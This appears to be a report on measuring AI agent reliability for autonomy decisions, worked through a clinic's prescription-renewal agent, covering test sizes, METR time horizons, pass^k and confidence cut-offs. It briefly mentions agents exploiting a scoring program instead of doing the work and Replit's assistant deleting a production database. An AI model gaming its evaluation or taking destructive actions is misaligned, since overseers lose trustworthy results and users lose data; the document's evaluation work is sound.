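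For cars, Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a run. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse than human drivers, a test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Showing that the cars are better would take much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower than the human one, a test of 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of showing an improvement. An 80% chance would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

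Ten years later, Waymo has come close to the smallest of these figures. The mileage it lists for its five cities adds up to about 221 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* reports a pace of more than four million miles a week, which would have taken the fleet past 275 million during the summer. That distance would support the claim about deaths only if there had been none, and the claim of a 20% improvement needs 40 times as many miles.

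The data are much stronger for more common events, as Kalra and Paddock expected. Waymo reports 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94%. That implies roughly 50 expected crashes and three actual ones, a difference far too large to be luck. The result applies to the places where the cars drive, which are only urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). For a single city, the evidence can be very weak. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious-injury crashes over the 5.4 million miles its cars covered. The cars had none, according to ArenaEV, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same result.

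The clinic faces this problem when it sets a separate limit for dangerous doses. If it will accept a dangerous dose in one of every 100,000 renewals, it needs to see about 300,000 renewals without one. At 10,000 requests a year, that would take 30 years.

### What a prior claim can add

Stricter claims need evidence from outside the test, such as the software's record in other clinics or an analysis of how it works. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the test results. The assessor first states a prior, which is how likely each possible failure rate is before the test, and then updates it with the results. But hardly anyone has grounds for a full prior, which assigns a probability to every failure rate from 0 to 100%.

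In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor doesn't have to specify a full prior, only how likely the failure rate is to lie in each of a few ranges, for example below one in a million, or between one in a million and one in 10,000. Many priors fit those statements, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest probability that the next m requests will all succeed. The assessor reports that probability as a lower bound, which holds whichever of those priors is right.

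Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how much testing this takes. In one example, the assessor assumes very little before testing: a one-in-a-million chance that the failure rate is below one in a million, and a one-in-10,000 chance that it is below one in 10,000. These assumptions agree with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, so the two methods start from compatible beliefs. The table shows how many runs each method needs.

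| Claim about future requests | Uniform prior, no failures | Conservative method, no failures | Conservative method, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next 46 all succeed, with probability 99.0% | 4,602 | 46,861 | 52,320 |
| The next 500 all succeed, with probability 90.2% | 4,602 | 49,322 | 54,417 |
| The next 1,000 all succeed, with probability 82.2% | 4,602 | 51,882 | 56,634 |

Being cautious about the prior multiplies the number of test runs needed by ten or more. In the first row, the worst prior puts nearly all its weight on a failure rate of about one in 4,200. A system with that failure rate is unlikely to complete 46,861 runs without failing, but if it does, it is still too likely to fail in the next 46. The assessor's statements don't rule out such a system, so only more testing can make this possibility negligible.

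Even after almost 52,000 runs without a failure, the assessor can claim only an 82% chance that the next 1,000 requests will all go well, and the clinic receives that many in about five weeks. If the assessor had set the upper line at one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, a single failure would have made all three claims impossible to support, no matter how many successes followed.

Stronger prior evidence would help, and the method lets an assessor assign a probability that the software contains no faults. That might be reasonable for a simple shut-off program, but it is hard to see what could justify it for a language model. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that, for very strict requirements, the prior statements will strongly influence the answer, and that researchers still need to find cases where someone can justify them. For an AI agent, the method is mainly useful for showing how much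 a reliability claim depends on the assessor's prior beliefs.

### What breaks the formula

All these numbers are valid only if each run is an independent draw from the cases the system will meet in use and the scoring is correct. AI benchmarks often meet neither condition.

The easiest mistake is to count repeated runs of the same task as independent trials. Suppose the clinic's 300 clean runs consist of 60 requests with five attempts at each. If the system always gives the same answer to the same request, the clinic has only 60 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9% instead of 1%. If the attempts vary somewhat, the bound lies between these two figures. When each task has m runs whose outcomes have correlation r, a total of n runs carries about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With five attempts and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs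 are equivalent to about 100 independent ones, and the bound is 3%. Repeating a task is useful for measuring whether an agent behaves consistently, which is why Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times in their reliability study.

Different tasks can also be related. A designer may write 300 requests from ten templates, or take them all from one doctor's patients, and a system that handles one request correctly will probably handle similar ones correctly too. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that even small departures from independence can significantly change the conservative results.

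The mix of cases also matters, as the patients with changed kidney function showed earlier. Wiesbrock notes that testers can reweight old results to match real use, but that they must then recalculate the confidence.

Even a representative test gives little information about small groups. If patients with changed kidney function make up 5% of requests, a 300-run test includes about 15 of them. If all 15 runs succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate for those patients is still 18%. To show a 99% success rate for this group, the clinic needs 299 requests from such patients alone. Wiesbrock describes a hypothetical train system that meets its overall limit for missing people on the track but misses people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate.

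Selective reporting also undoes the guarantee. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If a supplier tests 14 such versions and shows the clinic only the best result, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. The same problem can arise when someone adjusts a setting after seeing the results. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set the age limit in their checkout software just above the highest age it estimated for any under-age person in the test, so any system would pass this test. They acknowledge that this can make reliability look better than it is, and offer their sample sizes only as a rule of thumb.

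A developer may also fix the cause of a failure and start counting again from zero. Earlier research cited by Salako and Muhammad says it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing. With the uniform prior, one failure then roughly doubles the total number of runs needed to support the first claim in the table, from 4,602 to 9,229.

The answer key may be wrong too. If 1% of its answers are mistaken, a flawless system will appear to fail on 1% of tasks. It then has a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test, the same as a system that really fails on 1% of tasks.

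Real benchmarks have had far worse answer keys than that. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and report an earlier finding that 24 of its 50 airline tasks contained errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. They kept the other 26, and the agents' accuracy rose significantly. But with so few tasks, even an agent that got all of them right would have an upper bound of 11% on its failure rate.

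METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, estimates time horizons, which are the task lengths, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds at a given rate. To estimate a 99% horizon, METR says it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Its original study had about 170 tasks in all. Without enough variety, the benchmark could leave out the kind of task that the agent would fail in actual use. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If faults held every model's score down to 98%, METR would estimate all their 99% horizons as zero.

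The clinic could have a pharmacist recheck every apparent failure and stop counting those caused by errors in the answer key. This is worth doing, but on its own it can only raise the score, because nobody looks for wrong answers that the key accepted. The pharmacist also has to check a random sample of the passes, and the same formula gives the sample size. To show that fewer than one pass in 1,000 is really a failure, the pharmacist would have to check about 3,000 passes and find nothing wrong.

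## Using task length as the limit

The renewal test covers one short, repetitive job. Suppose the clinic's agent can also compare a hospital discharge letter with a patient's prescriptions, which takes a doctor 15 minutes, or audit a year of repeat prescribing, which takes several days. Agents tend to fail more often on jobs that take people longer, so the clinic could set its autonomy limit by task length and let the agent finish alone any job that would take a doctor less than a set time. To choose that time, the clinic needs to know how quickly the success rate falls as jobs get longer. METR's time horizons are the best-known measurement of this, although nearly all the data come from software work.

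### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the task length at which an agent succeeds at a given rate. They used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the file that contains a script from a list of four. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

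The measurement has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average.
2. The agent attempts the same tasks several times each, and a scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length along the bottom and the chance of success up the side.
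4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% horizon.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation runs each task six times, and its staff check suspicious runs in case the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work.

The curve has the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(T₅₀ / t)

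where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, meaning successes per failure. When t equals T₅₀ the odds are even, and each doubling of t lowers their logarithm by b. The fit finds the values of T₅₀ and b that suit each agent's results best.

Both horizons come from the same two numbers, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. METR acknowledges that an agent that improves only on very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. This happens because the improvement flattens the whole fitted curve. A clinic that tied its limit to the 80% figure might then have to tighten the limit after an upgrade that made the agent no worse at any task.

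### What a time horizon is not

A 16-hour horizon measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent can work unaided. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could easily share them out.

The figure also doesn't justify delegating every task shorter than 16 hours. METR explicitly rejects that reading and points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Delegating all of these tasks would therefore leave about a third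 of them wrong even after repeated attempts, and a task's length would give little indication of whether it was one of them.

A task's length also depends on who is timed. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. When Kwa and colleagues tested some repair jobs on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. If the ratio were similar in medicine, a job that takes a patient's regular doctor five minutes could count as a 25- to 90-minute task.

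### From a required rate to a maximum length

The clinic needs a success rate of 99% or 99.9%, but METR publishes no horizons for success rates above 80%. To derive a usable limit from the published horizon, the clinic has to assume the shape of a part of the curve that nobody has measured well.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest shape. For every minute of human work that a task contains, the agent has the same chance of making a mistake that sinks the whole task, however far it has already got. The success rate then falls in the same way as the amount of a radioactive substance:

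p = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord suggests this happens because long tasks are chains of smaller ones that must all succeed, and because agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Solving for t gives t = T₅₀ × log₂(1/p). For 99%, log₂(1/p) is about 0.0145, so the 99% length is about T₅₀/70.

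The logistic curve gives a shorter length. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With a slope b of 0.6, the 80% horizon is five times shorter. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which at that slope requires halving the task length almost eight times. The 99% length is therefore about T₅₀/200.

METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. For an agent with a horizon of exactly 16 hours, the two curves give these limits:

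| Required success rate | Maximum length, half-life model | Maximum length, logistic curve with slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 14 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 20 seconds |

The discharge letters take 15 minutes, which is just over the limit on one curve and three times the limit on the other. At the clinic's break-even success rate of 99.9%, hardly any job is short enough to fall within the limit.

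It is hard to tell from the existing data which column is right. Ord compared the half-life curve with METR's results for six agents and found that it fitted about as well overall as the logistic one, better for some agents and worse for others. The logistic limit is also very sensitive to small changes in slope. At 99%, it would be about 10 minutes if the 80% horizon were a quarter of the 50% horizon instead of a fifth, and two and a half minutes if it were a sixth.

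The shortest tasks in the original suite also differ in kind from the rest. All 66 tasks that take up to 30 seconds are single steps, and Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between tasks of less than a minute and longer ones. A limit of 20 seconds would therefore be based largely on questions like the one about the four files.

Under the half-life model, splitting a long job into short ones does not by itself raise the chance of success. The 16-hour agent has a 71% chance of completing an eight-hour job. The clinic could divide the job into 34 pieces of about 14 minutes, each with a 99% success rate, but the chance that all 34 succeed is still 71%. Splitting helps only if somebody checks each piece and catches any mistakes before the next one begins.

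### When the failure rate is not constant

Ord has since dropped the half-life idea. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's conclusion that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". Ord now thinks that this rate, the chance of failing in the next minute given success so far, falls as a task goes on.

The evidence for this comes from Weibull curves, which have the formula p = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale and κ sets the shape. When κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the half-life model. When κ is below 1, the hazard rate seems to fall with time. Zhao reports that Hamilton (2026) found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models and about 0.37 for people.

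A falling hazard rate shortens the task length that corresponds to 99% success. If the 50% horizon stays at 16 hours and more of the failures happen early, short tasks must fail more often than the half-life model predicts. The 99% length is about nine minutes with κ at 0.9 and 50 seconds with κ at 0.6.

Zhao argues that these curves can't show what happens within a task, because each point on them comes from different tasks. In an invented example, half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of 96 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of five hours. The agent's hazard rate is constant within each task, and its overall 50% horizon is 16 hours. But most of the long tasks it completes are easy, so the combined curve flattens out and looks as if the hazard rate were falling. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original essay. Zhao proves more generally that if a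 logistic curve's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it usually is, the curve could have come from a constant, falling or even rising hazard rate.

For the clinic, the two explanations lead to different rules. In the invented example, the 99% length is about 8 minutes over all tasks, but 84 minutes for the easy type and only 4 for the hard type. A single 8-minute limit would exclude a lot of easy work and still allow hard tasks with a success rate of only 98%. If the clinic can tell the types apart, it should set a limit for each.

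Running the same task repeatedly gives more information because agreement between runs shows how much tasks differ. According to Zhao, a separate group analysed METR's repeated runs this way and found that hazard rates rise during a task, the opposite of what the Weibull curves suggested. Both readings depend on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as they would be on their own.

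Zhao tested that assumption on artificial tasks in which a program could check every step. In four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, doubling the number of steps requested made the models less accurate on the steps that the long and short versions shared. The longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. If real work behaves the same way, splitting a job into pieces may help after all, because each piece is easier when the agent isn't also handling the rest. Nobody has shown this for clinical work, and the results from artificial tasks don't show how large the gain would be.

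### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Both curves in the table are based on the assumption that shorter tasks are steadily easier. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a method from exam marking that estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability together. They then modelled the relationship between difficulty and the time humans take as a flexible curve, called a spline, instead of a straight line.

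Difficulty rose with the logarithm of human completion time over most of the range but barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. The paper's curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard logistic curve did, by all 12 scores calculated.

The 99% limits of 14 minutes and 5 minutes both fall within this flat stretch. A clinic that shortened its limit from 30 minutes to 2 would give up a lot of useful work and might gain almost no reliability. The limit is also very sensitive to the required rate here. If an agent succeeded on 98.9% of tasks throughout the stretch, a 99% requirement would put its limit below 2 minutes, while an agent at 99.1% could have a limit above 30 minutes.

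This may apply less to the newest agents. Most of the improvement in prediction came from older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the spline and the logistic curve nearly coincide for the strongest agents. But a gap too small to see on a chart can still separate a success rate of 98.9% from one of 99.1%.

Tasks of equal length can differ widely in difficulty, which affects even the published 80% horizons. Moss (2026), cited by Zhao, allowed for these differences and found that the 80% horizon shifts by about a factor of ten depending on whether it describes a typical task of a given length or the average over all tasks of that length. The average applies to an organisation that sends the agent every task under its limit, because those tasks include the unusually hard ones.

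### How precise current horizons are

The published horizons of the best agents have grown quickly and become less certain. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on it, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier intervals (METR, 2026).

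Claude Opus 4.6 followed within three months, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the interval for this estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the agent could already do nearly everything in the suite, which had few very long tasks left to tell strong agents apart. The limit on task length is therefore just as uncertain. At a required success rate of 99%, the half-life model gives a limit of 5 to 57 minutes, and the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 gives 1.5 to 20 minutes.

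In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the new suite has much longer tasks, most with estimated human completion times, and judgement-heavy tasks on which agents still do worse than people. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months.

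An agent with a 50% horizon of one working week (40 hours) has a 99% horizon of 35 minutes under the half-life model and 12 minutes under the logistic curve. If the ratio between the horizons stays fixed, the half-life model also implies that agents will do week-long tasks with 99% success in a little under two years at the new pace, compared with about four years at Ord's original seven-month doubling time.

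Horizons on ordinary office work may be far shorter. Faisal reports that the author Ramez Naam calculated 80% horizons for the work employees actually give AI, using internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. The results were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 41 and 33 times higher. For an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, both curves give a 99% length of less than a minute.

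METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take hundreds of extra tasks, and those tasks would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. The results would also depend heavily on analysis choices. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. Even if that is right, the clinic could use the trend only to estimate how fast its limit might grow, not to decide where the limit should start.

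The human times add another error, because the standard analysis treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons' confidence intervals became 14% wider, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 14-minute limit could be 6 minutes or 32. The clinic can avoid some of this error by timing its own jobs the way METR does, since a bias shared by both sets of times cancels out.

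### What task length leaves out

A task's length doesn't determine how much harm a mistake can do. Suppose the clinic had a perfect curve and a limit of five minutes. A doctor takes perhaps two minutes to decide whether to renew a blood thinner, so the agent could make that decision alone, even though a wrong one can kill. The same limit would stop the agent from rewriting the clinic's hay fever leaflets, which takes three hours, even though the worst mistake would only be embarrassing. Replit's assistant deleted a production database, as mentioned earlier, and that kind of action takes a person seconds.

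Task length can at best predict how often the agent fails, and there is no reason to think failures on short tasks do less damage. Nearly all of the clinic's renewals are short, so a five-minute limit would exclude almost none of them. A length limit therefore can't replace a list of actions that always need approval, but it could supplement one for jobs where failures only cost money.

Horizons from one field are also a poor guide to another. In 2025, METR applied its method to other kinds of work. It found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Many clinics have old record systems that an agent can use only by reading the screen and clicking. If the ratio still held, an agent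 with a 16-hour horizon on software tasks would have a horizon of 10 to 24 minutes on these systems. By the half-life model, it would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person no more than 8 to 21 seconds, which is barely enough time to find the right patient's record.

In some fields, task length hardly predicts success. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming job and an AI model's success on it, although price ought to reflect the hours involved, and METR says it still doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time correlates only weakly with AI success in understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a weak predictor across a wide range of job tasks. Ord's examples are simple spatial puzzles, which people solve quickly and AI can't, and rote mathematics, which takes people a long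 time but which AI can do. Where length and difficulty are unrelated, a shorter limit reduces the work the agent can do without lowering its failure rate.

### Length as a proxy within one field

Task length predicts success much better within software, the field METR has sampled most heavily. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time humans need accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates on the original software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticize how METR draws its curve, also conclude that human time is a strong predictor across the software suite as a whole, though not within the range from 2 to 30 minutes.

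Task length is also easier to put in a written rule than most other predictors of failure, because staff can estimate it before the agent starts. A receptionist who sorts incoming jobs may not know how hard a discharge letter is for a language model, but can learn roughly how long a doctor takes to write one.

A clinic that wants to use length this way should measure the curve on its own work rather than use one measured on software tasks. It could take discharge letters from its records, have doctors who don't know the patients time themselves on a sample, and sort the letters into bands, such as under 5 minutes, 5 to 15 and 15 to 60. It would then test the agent in each band against the required success rate. A 99% requirement means about 300 different letters per band without a failure. The agent may work alone up to the top of the longest band it passes, provided it also passes every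 shorter one.

This takes far more testing than dividing a published horizon by 70 or 200, but it needs no assumption about hazard rates or slopes. It also exposes any flat stretch, where the agent does about equally well in neighbouring bands. In that case, length doesn't separate the letters the agent handles well from those it handles badly, so the clinic should sort them by something else, such as the number of drugs that changed in hospital, and test again.

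## Consistency, and handing over uncertain cases

Suppose the clinic runs two agents many times on each of the same requests, and both succeed in 90% of runs. The first agent always fails on the same tenth of the requests, while the second fails on each request in about a tenth of its runs. The clinic may be able to avoid the first agent's failures by sending those requests to a doctor, as in the earlier blood thinner example, but it can't avoid the second agent's failures this way.

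### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (2024), the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, includes a measure that distinguishes these two agents. The measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds on all k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The first agent's pass^8 is 90%, because it always succeeds on the other nine-tenths of the requests. The second agent's is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

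If each patient makes the same renewal request every month for eight months, the first agent makes a mistake for the same 10% of patients every month, while the second makes at least one mistake for 57% of them. Both make the same number of mistakes in total. A low pass^k therefore doesn't indicate more harm overall, and the clinic can't use it in place of the success rate in its break-even calculation.

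To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and averages C(c, k)/C(n, k) over the tasks. An agent that succeeds in seven of eight runs of a task has an estimated pass^4 of 35/70, or 50%, on that task. Raising 7/8 to the fourth power gives 59%, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

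Raising the overall success rate to the power k errs in the other direction, giving 43% for both agents although the first one's true figure is 90%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that pass^k is never lower than this estimate when runs share a condition such as the difficulty of the task. A large gap between the two is a sign that the runs are not independent.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the estimate also requires every attempt to start from the same state. If the first run issues a renewal, it changes the patient record, so the clinic has to restore the database before the second. Even then, repeated runs don't count as extra tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, and counting every run as a separate task gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the success rate instead of 7.3.

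Repetition can also help the clinic decide what to hand over. Suppose the agent makes a yes-or-no decision on each request twice, and the clinic hands the request to a person whenever the answers differ. The second agent would give different answers on 18% of requests. It would be wrong both times on 1%, so about 1.2% of the decisions it made alone would be mistakes, down from 10%. The first agent would always give the same answer twice, so its error rate would stay at 10%. Real agents make both scattered errors, which are easier to catch by repetition, and consistent errors, which are easier to prevent by not giving the agent the requests that cause them.

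### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues based their argument for stricter requirements at higher autonomy on a large set of measurements. They divide reliability into four dimensions taken from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
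| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when conditions change | Success rate under the change ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | 1 − violation rate × average severity |

The consistency dimension also includes how similar the agent's actions are from run to run, and how much its costs vary. The formula in the table gives 1 if a task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The clinic's first agent would score 1 and its second 0.64. Measuring over only a few runs tends to overstate consistency. For example, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average over five runs, instead of 0.

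The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which released them between March 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues ran them on the 26 verified τ-bench tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web, read files and run code. They ran each task five times, with the models' random sampling switched off where possible. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load. They then disturbed the tasks in three ways:

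- They reworded each task five times in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- They made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, mostly through timeouts, server errors and rate limits.
- They renamed data fields and changed the formats of dates and times.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model looked through the record for broken rules.

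Over these two years of releases, calibration (whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate) improved noticeably, though agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Newer models also broke far fewer rules, and wrong refunds and charges remained the most common violation. Consistency hardly improved. Agents often solved a task on some attempts and failed it on others, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents' ability to distinguish successes from failures improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA.

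Most agents handled failed tool calls and changed formats well. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where several models became much less accurate. A test with tidy wording could therefore overstate how well an agent will do at a clinic where patients write their own requests.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of real work, and that they used only one set of supporting software on each. Their safety results depend on a language model's judgement, and switching off random sampling may have made agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. They also left out deliberate attacks. Other researchers could reasonably choose different measures or weights. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so the results can't show whether the models released this autumn are more consistent.

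### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Newer models do appear in a benchmark of simple questions from Google researchers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, whose members differ only in details such as names, order or layout. The researchers asked each question six times and used the answers to estimate how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, which requires 16 correct answers.

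The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 tries had to succeed. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Refusals account for 4.4 of those points. In a clinic, a refused request would go to a doctor, which is much better than a wrong prescription.

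Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. GPT-6.2 Astra was close to the clinic's first agent, succeeding on 97.8% of questions on one try and 97.5% on four tries in a row.

Most of these consistent failures didn't follow the boundaries between types of question, which makes them harder to exclude with a rule. Each of the 12 best models, when it failed anywhere in a family, usually failed on only one of the four versions and got the other three right on all six tries. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. A rule that sent every question of this type to a person would also send many that the agent answers correctly. A test with only one version of each question could easily miss the failure.

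A coarser rule works better, because 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The clinic would have good reason not to give the agent photographs of handwritten prescriptions, even if the agent handles typed requests well.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so the 86% is not an estimate for everyday questions. It also has no human equivalent, because people working alone and without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they would do so repeatedly or on all four versions.

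### Confidence as a signal

Even if the requests that an agent gets wrong have no visible feature in common, the agent may be less confident about them. The clinic can set a confidence cut-off, let the agent act alone on requests above it, and escalate the rest. Whether this works depends on two properties that are easy to confuse.

Calibration means that stated confidence matches the success rate, so that 80% of decisions made with 80% confidence are right. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by grouping results by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups. Discrimination means that successes get higher confidence than failures. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, which is 50% for an agent whose confidence contains no information and 100% for one that separates the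 two perfectly.

An agent that reports 99% confidence in every renewal and gets 99% of them right has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so any confidence cut-off would let through either all its renewals or none. A badly calibrated agent with good discrimination is more useful, because the clinic can measure how often decisions above each confidence level are right.

The risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate among the requests that the agent handles alone (risk) changes with the share of requests it handles alone (coverage). When the clinic raises the cut-off, coverage shrinks, and risk also falls if discrimination is good. Otherwise the curve is flat, and the clinic's doctors take on more work while the agent's remaining decisions are as risky as before.

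Rabanser and colleagues found that most models had a modest ability of this kind on GAIA. On τ-bench, most curves looked no different from random selection, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. Kelly and colleagues report that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. But the researchers didn't count how often models hedge when they are right, so these figures don't show whether hedging would work as a signal of error.

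Agents can also be poor at deciding when not to proceed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) sorts analytical tasks into those where an agent should go ahead, divert or stop. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right on all three attempts at a task, and the best did so on only 11% of these tasks.

Besides using the agent's self-reported confidence, a developer can have a second model judge its work or train a separate program to predict failures from its record of actions. Disagreement between two runs may also be a useful signal. Rabanser and colleagues used self-ratings because the standard interfaces to leading models don't provide the models' internal probabilities, and because a trained predictor needs cases with known answers. The clinic needs such cases anyway to set a cut-off, so it could try a predictor too.

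Some requests should go to a doctor however confident the agent is. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a method for specifying and testing business agents. It distinguishes a search that fails from one that reliably finds nothing. If the clinic's laboratory system is down, the agent has no reason to treat a missing kidney result as normal. Under Song's rules, it must name the missing item and either decline to decide or escalate.

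### Setting a cut-off

To set a cut-off, the clinic needs calibration cases, which are past requests for which doctors have established the right decision. Suppose it has 2,500 of them and the agent gets 25 wrong, a success rate of 99%. The clinic chose a cut-off of 95 beforehand. The agent's confidence is above 95 on 2,000 of the requests, and it gets two of those wrong.

The Clopper-Pearson method from the section on trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the error rate above the cut-off. The other 500 requests, which contain 23 of the 25 errors, go to a doctor. Over 10,000 renewals, the agent would handle about 8,000 alone. It would make about eight mistakes, or 25 if the true rate were at the upper bound, compared with about 100 without the cut-off.

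This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the agent meets the clinic's break-even success rate of 99.9%. Showing this with two errors would take about 6,300 requests above the cut-off.

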